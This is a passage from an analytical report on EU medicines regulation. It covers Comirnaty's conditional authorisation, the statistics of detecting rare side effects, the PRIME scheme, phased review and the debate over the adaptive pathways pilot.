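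The company sent its last batch of data for these five obligations on 2 August 2021, the first working day after the end of July. When the CHMP assessed the first renewal that October, it had accepted only one of the five as fulfilled and had further questions about the others. In its *Assessment report on the annual renewal of the conditional marketing authorisation* (2021), the EMA still called compliance satisfactory, because the company had met the deadlines. That assessment was fair to the company, but the committee did not settle all the questions until February 2022, by which time people had received hundreds of millions of doses.

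### Why the EU did not use an emergency authorisation

The United Kingdom allowed the supply of the vaccine on 1 December 2020, and the United States followed on 11 December. Both used emergency authorisations, which permit the use of a product that has no marketing authorisation.

The EU had no emergency authorisation that covered all its members, but EU law let each country temporarily allow an unauthorised medicine in response to the spread of a disease. The UK, where EU medicines law still applied until the end of 2020, used its own version of this rule. If the 27 member states had done the same, they could have made separate decisions with different conditions, and the larger or better-staffed countries might have started vaccinating first. The conditional route gave every member state the same authorisation on the same day. In a statement carried by the Italian medicines agency, AIFA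 (2020), the EMA said conditional authorisation would provide "a controlled and robust framework" for vaccination across the EU. Britain also granted Comirnaty a marketing authorisation after the Commission's decision, according to the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator.

#### Evidence

The American legal standard is lower. The FDA can grant an emergency authorisation when it is reasonable to believe that a product may be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks. The CHMP has to find that the benefit-risk balance is positive and that the company is likely to supply complete data.

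In practice, the two agencies judged Comirnaty on the same trial. The FDA had asked vaccine makers for a median of at least two months' follow-up, more than the law required. Ghadanian and Schafheutle found no sign that the emergency route was quicker. For new COVID-19 vaccines and treatments that both agencies authorised, the median time was 23 days at the EMA and 28 at the FDA. Americans got these products first because companies applied to the FDA first.

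The legal difference mattered more after authorisation, because the EU's route came with published obligations, due dates and a yearly review. But an emergency authorisation can still lead to full approval. The FDA fully approved Comirnaty in August 2021, more than a year before the Commission converted the European conditional authorisation to a standard one.

#### Liability

When an EU country recommends or requires the use of an unauthorised medicine in an emergency, EU law protects the manufacturer from any resulting liability. A company with a conditional authorisation does not have this protection, so people injured by its vaccine can sue it under the ordinary rules. In the United States, a 2005 law protects makers of emergency vaccines from nearly all claims except those for wilful misconduct.

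The contracts made this difference smaller than it looks, because the governments that bought the vaccines agreed to compensate the companies for certain liabilities. An injured person in the EU could still bring a claim against the company, but taxpayers might end up paying the compensation.

#### Batch control

A state laboratory had to check each batch of Comirnaty before it went on sale. EU rules also normally require the company to test imported batches inside the EU. Some of the company's testing sites were in the United States, so the CHMP postponed this requirement, as it had with the manufacturing data. The company could rely on the US sites until 31 August 2021, by which time it had to move the testing to the EU.

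Because its procedure was fuller, the EU started vaccinating later than the UK, at a time when thousands of Europeans were dying of COVID-19 each day. Vaccine was scarce in those weeks, which limited the harm from the delay. The delay also allowed the CHMP to include suitable warnings from the first day. None of the vaccinated people followed for a median of two months had shown signs of an immediate allergic reaction, but before the CHMP finished its work, it learned of three cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in countries that had already begun vaccinating.

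### What a trial cannot see

A vaccine can have a side effect that nobody in its trial suffers. The "rule of three" estimates how common such a side effect could be. If *n* people receive the vaccine and none of them has the side effect, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from the chance of seeing no cases in a trial of *n* people. If the true rate is *p*, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because each person has a 1 − *p* chance of avoiding the side effect. The upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing no cases falls to 5%, since a trial with no cases would be surprising at any higher rate. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

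In Comirnaty's main trial, 21,720 people received at least one dose. If none of them had a particular side effect, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 7,240. At that rate, vaccinating 100 million people would cause more than 13,000 cases. This estimate assumes that doctors would notice every case and that the side effect appears before follow-up ends.

#### The AstraZeneca vaccine

The Commission conditionally authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine on 29 January 2021. About 12,000 people had received at least one dose in the trials behind the decision, so a side effect that none of them had could still affect up to 1 person in 4,000.

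Within weeks of the first vaccinations, doctors began reporting patients with an unusual combination of blood clots and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Some of the clots were in veins that drain the brain, and some patients died. The EMA estimated that the disorder affected about 1 in 100,000 vaccinated people, a rate 25 times lower than the lowest the trials could rule out.

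At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of cases among 12,000 people is 0.12, so the trials had roughly a 90% chance of containing no case. The company would have needed to vaccinate 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and doctors might well have dismissed a single case as a coincidence. Following the same 12,000 people for another two years would not have helped much, because most cases appeared within about three weeks of vaccination.

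More than a dozen European countries stopped or restricted use of the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021. On 18 March the EMA concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks, though it could not rule out a link with rare blood clots. On 7 April it found a possible link and recommended listing the clots as a very rare side effect. It did not restrict the vaccine by age.

National authorities reached different conclusions about who should get AstraZeneca's vaccine. France kept it for people aged 55 and over and Germany mainly for those aged 60 and over, while Denmark dropped it from its vaccination programme in April 2021. These decisions were compatible with the authorisation, which allows countries to use a vaccine but doesn't require them to. Age mattered because most of the reported cases of rare blood clots were in people under 60, who were also much less likely to die of COVID-19.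 Whether the benefits outweighed the risks for a young adult also depended on local infection rates and whether another vaccine was available.

The different age limits probably confused people, and the pauses may have made some more reluctant to accept any vaccine. But a single rule for the whole EU would not have reflected differences in local risk. AstraZeneca's vaccine later received a standard authorisation, which the Commission withdrew in 2024 after the company requested this for commercial reasons.

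Comirnaty also turned out to have a rare side effect, inflammation of the heart muscle and of the membrane around the heart. In July 2021 the EMA added warnings about it, and a letter about both Comirnaty and Moderna's vaccine went to doctors in every member state. The authorities detected the problems with AstraZeneca's vaccine and Comirnaty within months because so many people were being vaccinated and doctors were reporting what they saw, but this method detects a side effect only after it has harmed some people.

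### How approval removed the comparison group

The company planned to follow the participants in Comirnaty's main trial for two years after their second dose. The final report was meant to show how long protection lasted and whether side effects appeared later. For this, the company needed an unvaccinated group.

Once an effective vaccine had been authorised, it would have been hard to justify keeping the oldest participants in the placebo group unvaccinated for two years during a pandemic. The company offered the vaccine to participants who had received the placebo. By April 2022, 25,205 people in Comirnaty's trials had received a placebo and then the vaccine, according to EMA's *Assessment report on the renewal of the marketing authorisation assessment report* (2022).

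Once both groups are vaccinated, the trial can no longer show directly what the vaccine does. If 50 people in each group fall ill over the following six months, the vaccine might still be preventing 90% of cases in both groups, or it might have stopped working in both, and comparing the groups would not show which. The trial could also miss a side effect that appears after a year, since it would occur in both groups.

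The CHMP had anticipated this in December 2020, when it wrote that data on long-term protection would be available only to the extent that the trial could continue with a placebo group. It nevertheless made the final report of that trial the only clinical obligation. In 2022 the committee removed the obligation at the company's request, because vaccinating the placebo group had been "unavoidable" and further follow-up would no longer be informative. It also removed the obligation to finish the trial in children, where later doses had caused a similar problem. The company still had to submit both final reports eventually, but only as supporting data.

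The Commission then converted the conditional authorisation into a standard one. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 10.10.2022* (2022), it stated that the specific obligations "are fulfilled". The company had fulfilled the five on quality, but not the two on clinical trials, which the CHMP had removed. The decision does not disclose their removal.

The committee had good reasons to support conversion. People had received about 2.6 billion doses worldwide, and researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the general population. These comparisons have the same weakness as the insurance records in Ocaliva's case, but the vaccine's initial effect was so large that modest differences between the groups could hardly explain it. Such differences could more easily distort an estimate of the protection remaining after a year, or of a small benefit from an extra dose.

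The trial had also answered part of the question before it lost its placebo group. Its six-month results showed that efficacy against illness fell from about 96% in the first two months to about 84% after four months. Regulators used such evidence when they considered booster doses. The company then ran a randomised trial of a booster against a placebo, which also lost its placebo group. From September 2021, as some countries recommended boosters, participants could find out what they had received, and the company offered the booster to those given the placebo.

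Ocaliva's trial had a related problem, since its patients left or switched to the commercial drug. Losing the comparison group mattered less for Comirnaty because its main trial had shown a clear benefit before authorisation. When the evidence at approval is weak, that loss can leave it permanently unclear whether the drug works.

Some statisticians proposed at the time a blinded crossover, which preserves more of the comparison. Participants who first received the placebo get the vaccine, and the others get a placebo, without anyone knowing the order. Everyone ends up vaccinated, and researchers can compare people vaccinated recently with people vaccinated months earlier. This would have given better evidence on how protection fades, although not on harms that appear late in everyone. It would also have meant extra injections, and a delay for participants who wanted to know whether they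 were protected. The CHMP could have discussed this with the company before authorisation and written it into the obligation.

### Short follow-up and closed data

Critics objected that two months was too short to judge a vaccine meant for hundreds of millions of healthy people. Healthy people do have more to lose from a side effect than dying cancer patients, and they may reasonably expect better evidence. Regulators replied that most vaccine side effects appear within weeks and that waiting would lead to more deaths.

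Later safety evidence mostly supported the regulators. The rare clots usually appeared within weeks of vaccination and the heart inflammation within days. The trials were too small to detect these side effects, and no feasible trial would have been large enough to measure them well. Longer follow-up would have shown more about how long protection lasts. But if the EU had waited six months to learn that efficacy was falling towards 84%, it would still have wanted the vaccine, and many people would have died in the meantime.

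The complaint about data transparency is stronger. In the *BMJ* in January 2022, Doshi, Godlee and Abbasi pointed out that outside researchers still could not get the anonymised records of individual trial participants, and that Pfizer did not intend to consider requests for them until May 2025. Independent scientists need those records to repeat a company's analysis, and without them can check only its summary.

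The EMA responded to calls for openness by publishing more than usual, including clinical reports that it did not normally release at the time. Its assessment of Comirnaty is 140 pages long and describes the uncertainties frankly, but the EMA deleted information it considered commercially confidential. For example, readers can learn that the trial vaccine contained incomplete mRNA "up to a certain level", but not what that level was. A company may have a legitimate interest in keeping its manufacturing methods secret, but its interest in keeping trial results secret is much weaker, particularly when governments have bought the product for whole populations.

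The contracts were also partly secret, so the public could not fully check how much of the companies' financial risk governments had taken on. In July 2024 the General Court ruled that the Commission had not given the public enough access to the contracts, including the clauses on compensating the companies.

Ghadanian and Schafheutle conclude that the EU and US rules delivered medicines quickly without lowering the standards for safety or efficacy. This is a fair judgement of the efficacy evidence for Comirnaty, but it is too generous about the clinical data as a whole and the manufacturing data. Only six of the trials behind the EU's authorisations had finished by the time of the decisions, and the CHMP openly accepted gaps in the manufacturing data.

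### The temporary emergency marketing authorisation

The 2026 reform adds an EU-wide emergency authorisation alongside the conditional one. The Commission set out the design in its April 2023 proposal, whose articles appear in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2023)193* (2023).

Under the proposal, the Commission can grant a temporary emergency marketing authorisation only after the EU has formally recognised a public health emergency, and only for a medicine for a serious or life-threatening disease directly related to that emergency. The EMA must conclude that the medicine could be effective and that, given the threat, its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. This standard is close to the American one. The company does not yet need complete data on the medicine's quality or its effects in animals or people.

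| | Conditional authorisation in an emergency | Temporary emergency authorisation (2023 proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| What the EMA must conclude | The benefit-risk balance is positive | The medicine could be effective, and its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks |
| Company must be likely to supply complete data | Yes | Not a condition of approval, though the Commission can require further studies |
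| When it ends | After a year, unless the Commission renews it | When the EU declares the emergency over |
| What can follow | A standard authorisation | A conditional or standard authorisation |

Comirnaty would not have needed the temporary authorisation, because it met the stricter test within three weeks of the application. The temporary authorisation would matter more for a product with weaker evidence. Suppose a new virus kills one in five people it infects, and a company has a vaccine that produced a strong immune response in 2,000 volunteers, but nobody yet knows whether it prevents infection. The CHMP might be unable to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, but it could well conclude that the vaccine might work and is worth offering to nurses in the affected regions.

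Translarna stayed on sale while its renewal was pending, but under the proposal a temporary authorisation ends with the emergency. A company that wants to keep selling the medicine then has to apply for another authorisation with the evidence it has by that point. Countries can allow a transitional period so that patients already taking the medicine don't lose it suddenly. A weakness of tying the authorisation to the emergency is that if the emergency lasts three years, the authorisation can too, unless the Commission suspends or revokes it earlier.

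Earlier authorisation would also make it harder to keep a comparison group, so the company would have to secure one before the vaccine became widely available. One way to do this while doses are scarce is to choose by lottery which eligible people get them first. Those still waiting form a fair comparison group, and no available doses are withheld.

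## The PRIME scheme and earlier review of data

Conditional authorisation lets a company supply missing evidence after approval. The EMA's PRIME scheme, short for "priority medicines", is meant to reduce how much evidence is missing when the company applies. Since March 2016, the agency has used the scheme to give developers of promising medicines early and repeated advice on their trials. A PRIME medicine must still meet the same standard as any other to be authorised.

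Exemplib's company applied when it had finished a single-arm trial and was just starting its randomised trial. If it had approached the EMA a year earlier, when the drug had shrunk tumours in 10 of the first 25 patients, the agency's experts could have urged it to start the randomised trial at once, with survival as the main measure. The survival results would then have been two years away at the time of the application, instead of three.

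### Getting in and losing a place

*European Medicines Agency Guidance for applicants seeking access to PRIME scheme* (2026) restricts the scheme to medicines that are not yet authorised in the EU, target an unmet medical need and show the potential to meet that need to a significant extent. These criteria are the same as for accelerated assessment, but the EMA applies them earlier in development and accepts more uncertainty.

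Most developers need early results from patients to qualify for PRIME. Small companies and academic researchers can get "early entry" with convincing laboratory or animal data, provided the first human studies show that people tolerate the drug and absorb enough of it. These developers must apply again for full PRIME status once they have results from patients.

A medicine can also be too far advanced for the scheme, because the EMA usually has little left to advise on once the main trial is running. Companies estimated that they have only six to nine months between getting enough data to apply and settling their main trials, according to EMA's *PRIME*, a review of the scheme's first five years.

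Applying is free, and the CHMP aims to decide within 40 days. A rejected developer can ask for clarification but cannot appeal. An accepted one receives support in stages:

| When | What the developer gets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | A coordinator at the EMA who arranges the later support |
| After about a month | A rapporteur, who will also help lead the assessment of the eventual application |
| After three to four months | A kick-off meeting with the rapporteur and other experts about the whole development plan |
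| At major milestones | Scientific advice on the trials, with a faster procedure for urgent, narrow questions |
| 9 to 12 months before applying | A meeting about whether the company has followed the advice and whether its data are ready |
| 2 to 3 months before applying | A decision on whether the assessment will be accelerated |

The company also keeps a list of unresolved problems for the EMA and marks each one green, amber or red. Red means that a disagreement or uncertainty is likely to have a substantial effect on the evidence. The company chooses the colours itself, so the list works only if the company is candid.

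A medicine can lose its place in PRIME if new data make it look less promising or if better treatments arrive. The EMA can ask the company to justify staying in the scheme, and the CHMP can withdraw support if the medicine no longer meets the criteria. If Exemplib shrank hardly any tumours in the next 75 patients, the company might lose its rapporteur and meetings, but it could still apply for authorisation through the ordinary route.

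### The first five years

Developers made 384 requests to join PRIME between March 2016 and June 2021, and the EMA accepted 95 (25%). Small companies made more than half of the requests but succeeded only 19% of the time, compared with 33% for other applicants. Only 4 of the 18 requests for early entry succeeded, and the EMA accepted none of the five academic applicants. The developers with the least experience of regulation were therefore the least likely to be accepted, though they probably had the most to gain from advice.

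Regulators often disagree about which medicines are promising. By the end of 2020, developers had made 151 requests to both PRIME and the FDA's similar "breakthrough therapy" programme. The two agencies reached different decisions on 58 of them. Some of the disagreement comes from different entry criteria, since a developer can often approach the FDA at an earlier stage.

By June 2021, 21 PRIME medicines had completed the authorisation procedure. Eighteen received a positive opinion and one a negative opinion, and companies withdrew the other two. Ten of the 18 received a conditional authorisation.

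A success rate of 18 in 21 is weak evidence that the scheme works, because the EMA had picked these medicines for their promise. The EMA made a fairer comparison between 16 PRIME medicines and 23 others, all of which had started under accelerated assessment and received an opinion from 2018 onwards.

| | PRIME | Other medicines |
|---|---|---|
| EMA's average working time | 166 days | 166 days |
| Average pause while the company answered questions | 91 days | 140 days |
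| The same pause, small companies only | 97 days (4 medicines) | 298 days (5 medicines) |
| The same pause, larger companies only | 89 days (12 medicines) | 99 days (18 medicines) |
| Average number of major objections | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Kept the accelerated timetable to the end | 7 of 16 | 8 of 23 |
| Conditional authorisations among positive opinions | 8 of 16 | 4 of 22 |

The EMA worked no faster on the PRIME medicines. The 49-day saving came from shorter pauses in the review, and most of it came from small companies. Among larger companies the difference was only ten days. The small-company comparison group had five medicines, so one or two very slow applications could account for much of the apparent benefit.

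The two groups also differed in ways that make them hard to compare. Gene, cell and tissue therapies are complicated to assess, and they made up seven of the 16 PRIME medicines but only one of the 23 others. PRIME may therefore have helped more than the averages suggest. But companies that seek early advice may be better prepared anyway. Following the medicines that narrowly missed selection would be a better test, although there may be too few of them.

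Nobody knows whether PRIME shortens the development of medicines or improves the trials. When designing its review, the EMA decided that it could not reliably measure PRIME's effect on development time, because development time depends on the disease, the type of medicine and how well the company recruits patients. Trials usually take years and the assessment takes about a year, so the review measured the part of the process where PRIME had less time to save.

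The high share of conditional authorisations suggests that companies often still lack complete evidence at approval, even after early advice. The EMA interprets the share more favourably, as confirmation that it chose medicines that met a real need. Both interpretations are reasonable. In six of the eight cases in the table, the agency's advisers and the company had discussed a conditional authorisation during development, so they were partly using the scheme to plan for approval on incomplete data.

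The EMA estimates that these eight medicines could reach patients about 3.75 years earlier than if it had required complete data. But that gain comes from conditional authorisation, not PRIME. The estimate, like the EMA's similar figure for 2006 to 2016, also rises with the time companies have to deliver the evidence.

Blenrep, a PRIME medicine, had early support from the EMA but still reached the market on a study without a comparison group, and its confirmatory trial then failed. Oxbryta, a PRIME medicine for sickle cell disease, did worse. The EMA suspended its authorisation in September 2024 and later recommended keeping it suspended, because new trials had shown more deaths and more attacks of pain in patients taking it. These cases show that a medicine can look promising to experts who have followed it closely for years and still turn out badly, though they don't show that the agency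 gave bad advice.

### Later figures

PRIME has stayed small. The EMA accepted 13 medicines into the scheme in 2022, a record low, down from 20 in 2020, according to Citeline's *Requests For EMA PRIME Designation Fall But Improvements Are On The Way*. It accepted 15 of 56 requests (27%) in 2024, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2024*, and 16 medicines in 2025.

The CHMP recommended six PRIME medicines in each of those two years. In 2025, it recommended two of the six, the blood cancer treatments Aucatzyl and Zemcelpro, for conditional authorisation. Only two of that year's six, Brinsupri and Vimkunya, went through accelerated assessment, although the prospect of faster assessment is one of the scheme's main attractions.

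More than half of the PRIME applications that aimed for accelerated assessment in the first five years reverted to the normal timetable. According to the EMA's (2026) report on changes to the scheme, this often happened because companies had not fully followed the advice they were given or their data were not ready. A meeting 9 to 12 months before the application is meant to catch such problems. The EMA tested it from 2023 to 2025 and has made it permanent. Early results look encouraging, but few medicines have been through the whole process.

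### Phased review and Rasonque

PRIME involves the EMA while a company is planning its trials. Phased review, which works like the rolling review of the COVID-19 vaccines, lets the EMA assess trial results earlier. In 2026 the EMA used phased review for Rasonque (daraxonrasib), a pill for pancreatic cancer that has spread and has worsened after earlier treatment.

The EMA had identified Rasonque as a high priority through a separate project, the Cancer Medicines Pathfinder. The CHMP began its review in early July 2026, several months before it expected the complete application, according to HealthStat.gr's *EMA*. The committee assessed the quality, laboratory, animal and clinical data as the company delivered them, and recommended authorisation on 15 October. The Commission authorised the medicine in mid-November.

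The EMA says the review took less than 150 days. The Commission says it took just over 100 days, according to The Brussels Times' *Groundbreaking cancer drug approved in record time under EU reforms*. Both statements can be true, and the dates fit the lower figure. An ordinary assessment can take up to 210 days, not counting pauses.

The committee did not have to accept weaker evidence. The main trial randomly assigned 500 patients to Rasonque or to chemotherapy chosen by their doctors. Revolution Medicines (2026), the American company that makes the drug, reports a median survival of 13.2 months with Rasonque and 6.7 months with chemotherapy in the planned analysis. The hazard ratio was 0.40, so patients on Rasonque died at less than half the rate of those on chemotherapy. A later analysis put the median at 12.4 months and the hazard ratio at 0.49, a smaller but still large benefit. Patients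 and doctors knew which treatment each patient received, but this matters less for survival than for outcomes that depend on a doctor's judgement.

Rasonque was in some ways an easy case. Its company had already presented the main survival results at a cancer conference, so the CHMP had good reason to expect a strong application. With a less certain drug, the committee might spend months on the early batches of data and then see the main trial fail. That would waste the assessors' time and might delay other medicines, which is a reason to use phased review selectively. El Español's *Europa da luz verde al fármaco que promete revolucionar el cáncer* (2026) reports that the EMA will decide case by case, depending on whether a medicine addresses an unmet need or is a notable innovation for public health.

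A faster opinion also doesn't make the drug available to patients, because each country still has to decide what to pay for Rasonque and whether its health system will cover it. PRIME medicines have faced the same obstacle. Of the 13 authorised PRIME medicines for which the five-year review had sales information, five were on sale in more than ten EU countries and two in none.

### What the reform adds

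The CHMP reviewed Rasonque under the existing law, but the EMA expects the lessons from that review to help it use phased review under the new law. In its statement on the political agreement, the EMA also said that the reform would allow it to offer "strengthened PRIME support" and extended scientific advice, including joint advice with the bodies that assess whether medicines are worth paying for. Cutting the number of scientific committees should free experts to do this work.

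How much this changes will depend partly on who can enter the scheme. The five-year review favoured more flexible timing for any company with a promising medicine and a real need for support. The July 2026 guidance still limits early entry to small companies and academic researchers. The scheme also remains closed to new uses of authorised medicines, although the reform will allow the Commission to approve such uses conditionally.

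### When the adviser is also the judge

An agency that helps design a trial may find it harder to judge the results impartially. Suppose an EMA expert tells Exemplib's company that it can use tumour growth as the main measure instead of survival. Three years later, the drug has delayed growth by six weeks, and nobody knows whether patients live longer. If the same expert assesses the application, rejecting the trial's design means admitting that the advice was poor and that the company and its patients spent three years on the wrong study.

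Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into this problem in July 2017 on her own initiative. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot force them to change. Her findings are in *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* (2019).

At the EMA, a working party of experts drafts the scientific advice and the CHMP adopts it. Two coordinators lead the work on each request, and two rapporteurs later lead the assessment of the application. In about 10% of the assessments in 2017 and 2018, one of the rapporteurs had been a coordinator for the same medicine, and in one case each year both had.

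The EMA argued that its advice concerns how to run a trial and does not prejudge the results. The advice binds neither the company nor the agency, and whole committees make the decisions. The EMA also said that some fields have so few qualified experts that barring advisers from assessing applications could harm public health. National regulators and the industry mostly agreed. Many academics and civil society groups wanted different people to give the advice and assess the applications.

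O'Reilly accepted that early advice can benefit public health, but she thought that experts would naturally be reluctant to contradict their own advice. Because coordinators and rapporteurs write the first drafts, they can also strongly influence what the committees discuss. She wanted the EMA to:

- separate the two roles as far as possible
- make sure that at least one of the two rapporteurs had no earlier contact with the company about the medicine
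- consider experts' earlier roles when appointing rapporteurs
- publish its reasons whenever it could not avoid an overlap

She also asked for more openness about the advice itself. During the inquiry, the EMA began summarising companies' questions in its public assessment reports, but it still insisted on keeping the advice confidential until it had finished assessing the medicine. The EMA welcomed the decision's recognition that scientific advice is valuable and said the recommendations were in line with its own efforts to become more transparent.

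O'Reilly did not want the advice to stop, but she did ask for changes on the separation of roles. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, understated those requests when it took her inquiry to mean that not much needed to change.

PRIME makes that separation harder because it involves the future rapporteur in the medicine's development from the start. Under the current guidance, one of the advice coordinators should also come from the rapporteur's national delegation wherever possible, so that the two can share what they know. This continuity is useful, because an assessor who has followed a complicated gene therapy for four years will understand it better than a newcomer, but it is close to the opposite of what O'Reilly recommended.

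The available figures cannot show whether the overlap biases decisions. The EMA told the Ombudsman that 15% of companies that followed its advice failed to get an authorisation, compared with 25% of all applicants. This may be because the advice leads to better trials, because the agency is more lenient towards companies that did what it suggested, or because well-run companies are better both at following advice and at developing medicines. Blenrep is some evidence against serious bias, because the CHMP recommended ending the medicine's authorisation even though the EMA had supported it from an early stage.

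The PRIME timetable allows a compromise. The EMA appoints the co-rapporteur only six or seven months before the application, after most of the advice has been given. If it always chose someone who had played no part in that advice, one assessor would know the medicine's history and the other would have no earlier advice to defend.

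## The adaptive pathways pilot

PRIME gives companies earlier advice but keeps a single approval decision. From 2014 to 2016 the EMA piloted a more ambitious idea, adaptive pathways, which would replace that decision with a series of planned steps. Critics feared it would let weakly tested drugs onto the market and leave health systems paying for them.

### The idea

Hans-Georg Eichler, then the EMA's senior medical officer, and colleagues set out the idea in *Adaptive licensing* (2012). They objected that approval instantly turns an experimental drug into one that everybody presumes safe and effective, although nobody has learned anything new about it that day. Their three-part plan was for regulators to admit the uncertainty and reduce it in stages.

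The first was staged approval. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 people who develop Exemplib's cancer each year have a mutation that makes their tumours especially sensitive to the drug. The Commission would first authorise Exemplib for those 300, after a fairly small trial. The company would then test it in other patients, and the Commission would widen or narrow the authorised use as results came in. In another version, the first approval relies on a surrogate endpoint, and later studies test whether patients live longer. This version is very close to conditional authorisation, except that the company plans it from the start. The CHMP's chair, Tomas Salmonson, said many companies had asked for a conditional authorisation only once it became clear during the assessment that they would not get a standard one.

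The second part was evidence from routine care, often called "real-world data". It comes from patient registries, electronic health records and insurance claims, and it covers frail and elderly patients whom trials often exclude. Eichler and his colleagues wanted it to complement randomised trials.

The third part was to involve the organisations that decide on payment. In most European countries, a public health system or insurer pays for medicines. Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies advise these payers by judging how much a new medicine adds to existing treatments. Under adaptive pathways, HTA bodies and payers would discuss the company's plans before the main trials, so that the same studies could meet their needs and the EMA's.

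Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015) argued in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* that early access matters as much in slow diseases as in fast ones. Each patient has a period in which treatment can still help. If 2,000 people develop a disease each year, about 2,000 also reach the end of that period each year, whether it lasts six months or twenty years. A year's delay therefore means that about 2,000 people miss their chance of treatment. The arithmetic is right if the number of new cases is steady, but that chance matters only if the drug works. The argument also applies to almost any serious disease that gets steadily worse, so it gives no reason to keep early approval exceptional.

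They also argued that regulators had become much better at detecting harm after approval. Around 1960, doctors saw some 10,000 malformed babies before they connected them with thalidomide. With Pandemrix, a flu vaccine used in 2009, the first investigations of narcolepsy began after six reports. Faster detection means a dangerous drug harms fewer people before the authorities act. But these were unusual conditions that doctors could notice. Eichler and colleagues accepted that it was still hard to detect a small increase in something common, such as heart attacks among people with diabetes.

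### What the pilot found

The EMA launched the pilot in March 2014 and published EMA's *Final report on the adaptive pathways pilot* (2016) that August. Companies could propose medicines that were still in development. They had to plan for approval in stages, the involvement of HTA bodies and the use of real-world data alongside randomised trials. Brennan (2016), in *EMA to Continue Adaptive Pathways Program as Pilot Ends*, gives the numbers:

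| Stage | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 62 |
| Accepted for a first meeting | 20 |
| Selected for a second meeting | 18 |
| Went on to formal scientific advice | 7 |

Six of the last seven received joint advice from the EMA and HTA bodies. The six were two cancer drugs, two for blood diseases, one for infections and one for heart or circulatory disease. The EMA considered most of the 62 unsuitable and advised those companies to develop their drugs in the traditional way.

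All 18 companies at the second stage planned to use real-world data for more than monitoring safety. Some wanted to run a single-arm trial in a rare disease and compare the results with a registry of untreated patients. Others planned to collect data from patients who received the drug before approval, or to follow patients afterwards to see how long the benefit lasted.

According to passages from the final report quoted by Prescrire (2016), most of the companies' plans were vague about why the company wanted the data. The plans had too little practical detail to judge what the data could add to knowledge of the drug's safety, and even less on whether the data could confirm that the drug worked. The companies did not critically discuss bias or the quality of the data. Most also said little about pricing and reimbursement, although involving payers was a central aim of the pilot.

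Some of the difficulty was outside the companies' control. EFPIA told Brennan's publication that hospitals and countries recorded data to different standards and often could not link their systems. Even so, a company can't rely on follow-up data that nobody can yet collect properly.

Prescrire and its allies called the pilot a failure. The EMA described it as a "learning exercise", according to BioCentury's *EMA responds to IQWiG criticism of adaptive pathway* (2016). The pilot showed that regulators, companies and HTA bodies could discuss a development plan together, though the EMA and the HTA bodies found the work burdensome. It ended before any of the medicines had reached the market, so it could not show whether staged approval works. Outsiders also had little to judge it by, because the EMA kept the discussions confidential and its report did not identify the medicines or describe their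 trials. Companies may need privacy to discuss an early idea frankly, but the EMA was using these discussions to support a change in how it approves medicines.

### Whether weaker evidence would become normal

Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016) published the most detailed critique, *"Adaptive pathways" to drug authorisation*, in the *BMJ* that August, two weeks after the final report appeared. They pointed out that nearly half of the drugs that succeed in mid-stage trials fail in the large trials normally required before approval. They concluded that a drug approved after the mid-stage trials would have about a 50% chance of being ineffective, unsafe or both.

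This slightly overstates the problem, since companies also abandon drugs for other reasons. *Payers' Views of the Changes Arising through the Possible Adoption of Adaptive Pathways* (Ermisch, Bucsics et al., 2016) cites figures that separate the causes. About half of drugs fail at the late stage, two-thirds of them for lack of efficacy and more than a fifth over safety. Out of 100 drugs, at least 43 would therefore have reached the market without being effective or safe enough.

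EMA's *Adaptive pathways* (2016), a June reply to nine scientists, had already answered many of these points. Four of the nine also wrote the *BMJ* article. The agency said it would choose only medicines with good early evidence, and that each would still need a positive benefit-risk balance. It aimed to "pick the winners" and had selected only 20 of the first 60 proposals. Careful selection should bring the failure rate below 43 in 100, but the EMA had no pilot results to show by how much.

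The EMA also said that the "same benefit-risk standards" would apply. This is true in the sense that the committee would still ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but it might require less proof. Eichler and colleagues had written that it might decide on a "balance of probabilities with continuous monitoring" instead of waiting for clear and convincing evidence.

Stefan Lange, deputy director of the German HTA body IQWiG, told Reuters of adaptive pathways that there was "reasonable concern that it is intended to become the norm", as reported in Fierce Biotech's *National agency pushback against EMA fast track continues*. The EMA replied to the nine scientists that adaptive pathways was not for all medicines. Yet in 2015 Eichler and colleagues had predicted that it would become necessary for most new drugs. Ermisch and colleagues noticed the contradiction and asked for a precise definition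 of unmet medical need, which the consumer organisation BEUC also wanted.

IQWiG (2016) also doubted the evidence that would come later, because it concluded that neither the industry nor the EMA knew how to judge benefit and harm reliably from real-world data. Davis and colleagues cited hormone replacement therapy as a warning. Observational studies suggested that it protected women against heart attacks, but randomised trials later contradicted them. More than a dozen observational studies had also failed to settle whether pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, causes bladder cancer.

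The EMA answered that randomised trials can mislead as well, and that it would use observational data only to complement them. The EMA's *Adaptive Pathways Workshop* describes its best example, which came up at a meeting it held with critics and supporters in December 2016. The EMA had used a registry to support extending the use of Soliris, a drug for a rare blood disease, to patients who had not needed transfusions. The drug's effect was already known, so the EMA was using the registry to answer a much narrower question than whether the drug worked at all. An early approval on thin evidence would leave that larger question open.

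Workshop participants also heard about the Salford Lung Study, which randomly assigned patients to treatments during their ordinary care in and around Salford, England. This design keeps the main strength of a trial, randomisation, while including more typical patients. Some participants doubted that others could easily repeat the study, but IQWiG came to favour the approach. IQWiG (2025) reports that an international group saw substantial opportunities for randomised trials in registries and routine care.

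### Whether doctors would keep to the first group

Staged approval relies on doctors prescribing the drug only to the patients it is authorised for. In Europe, however, they can generally prescribe a medicine for other uses, which is known as off-label use. If Exemplib goes on sale for the 300 patients with the mutation, many doctors will want to try it on the other 1,700, who are dying of the same cancer. Those patients would take a drug that nobody had properly tested in people without the mutation.

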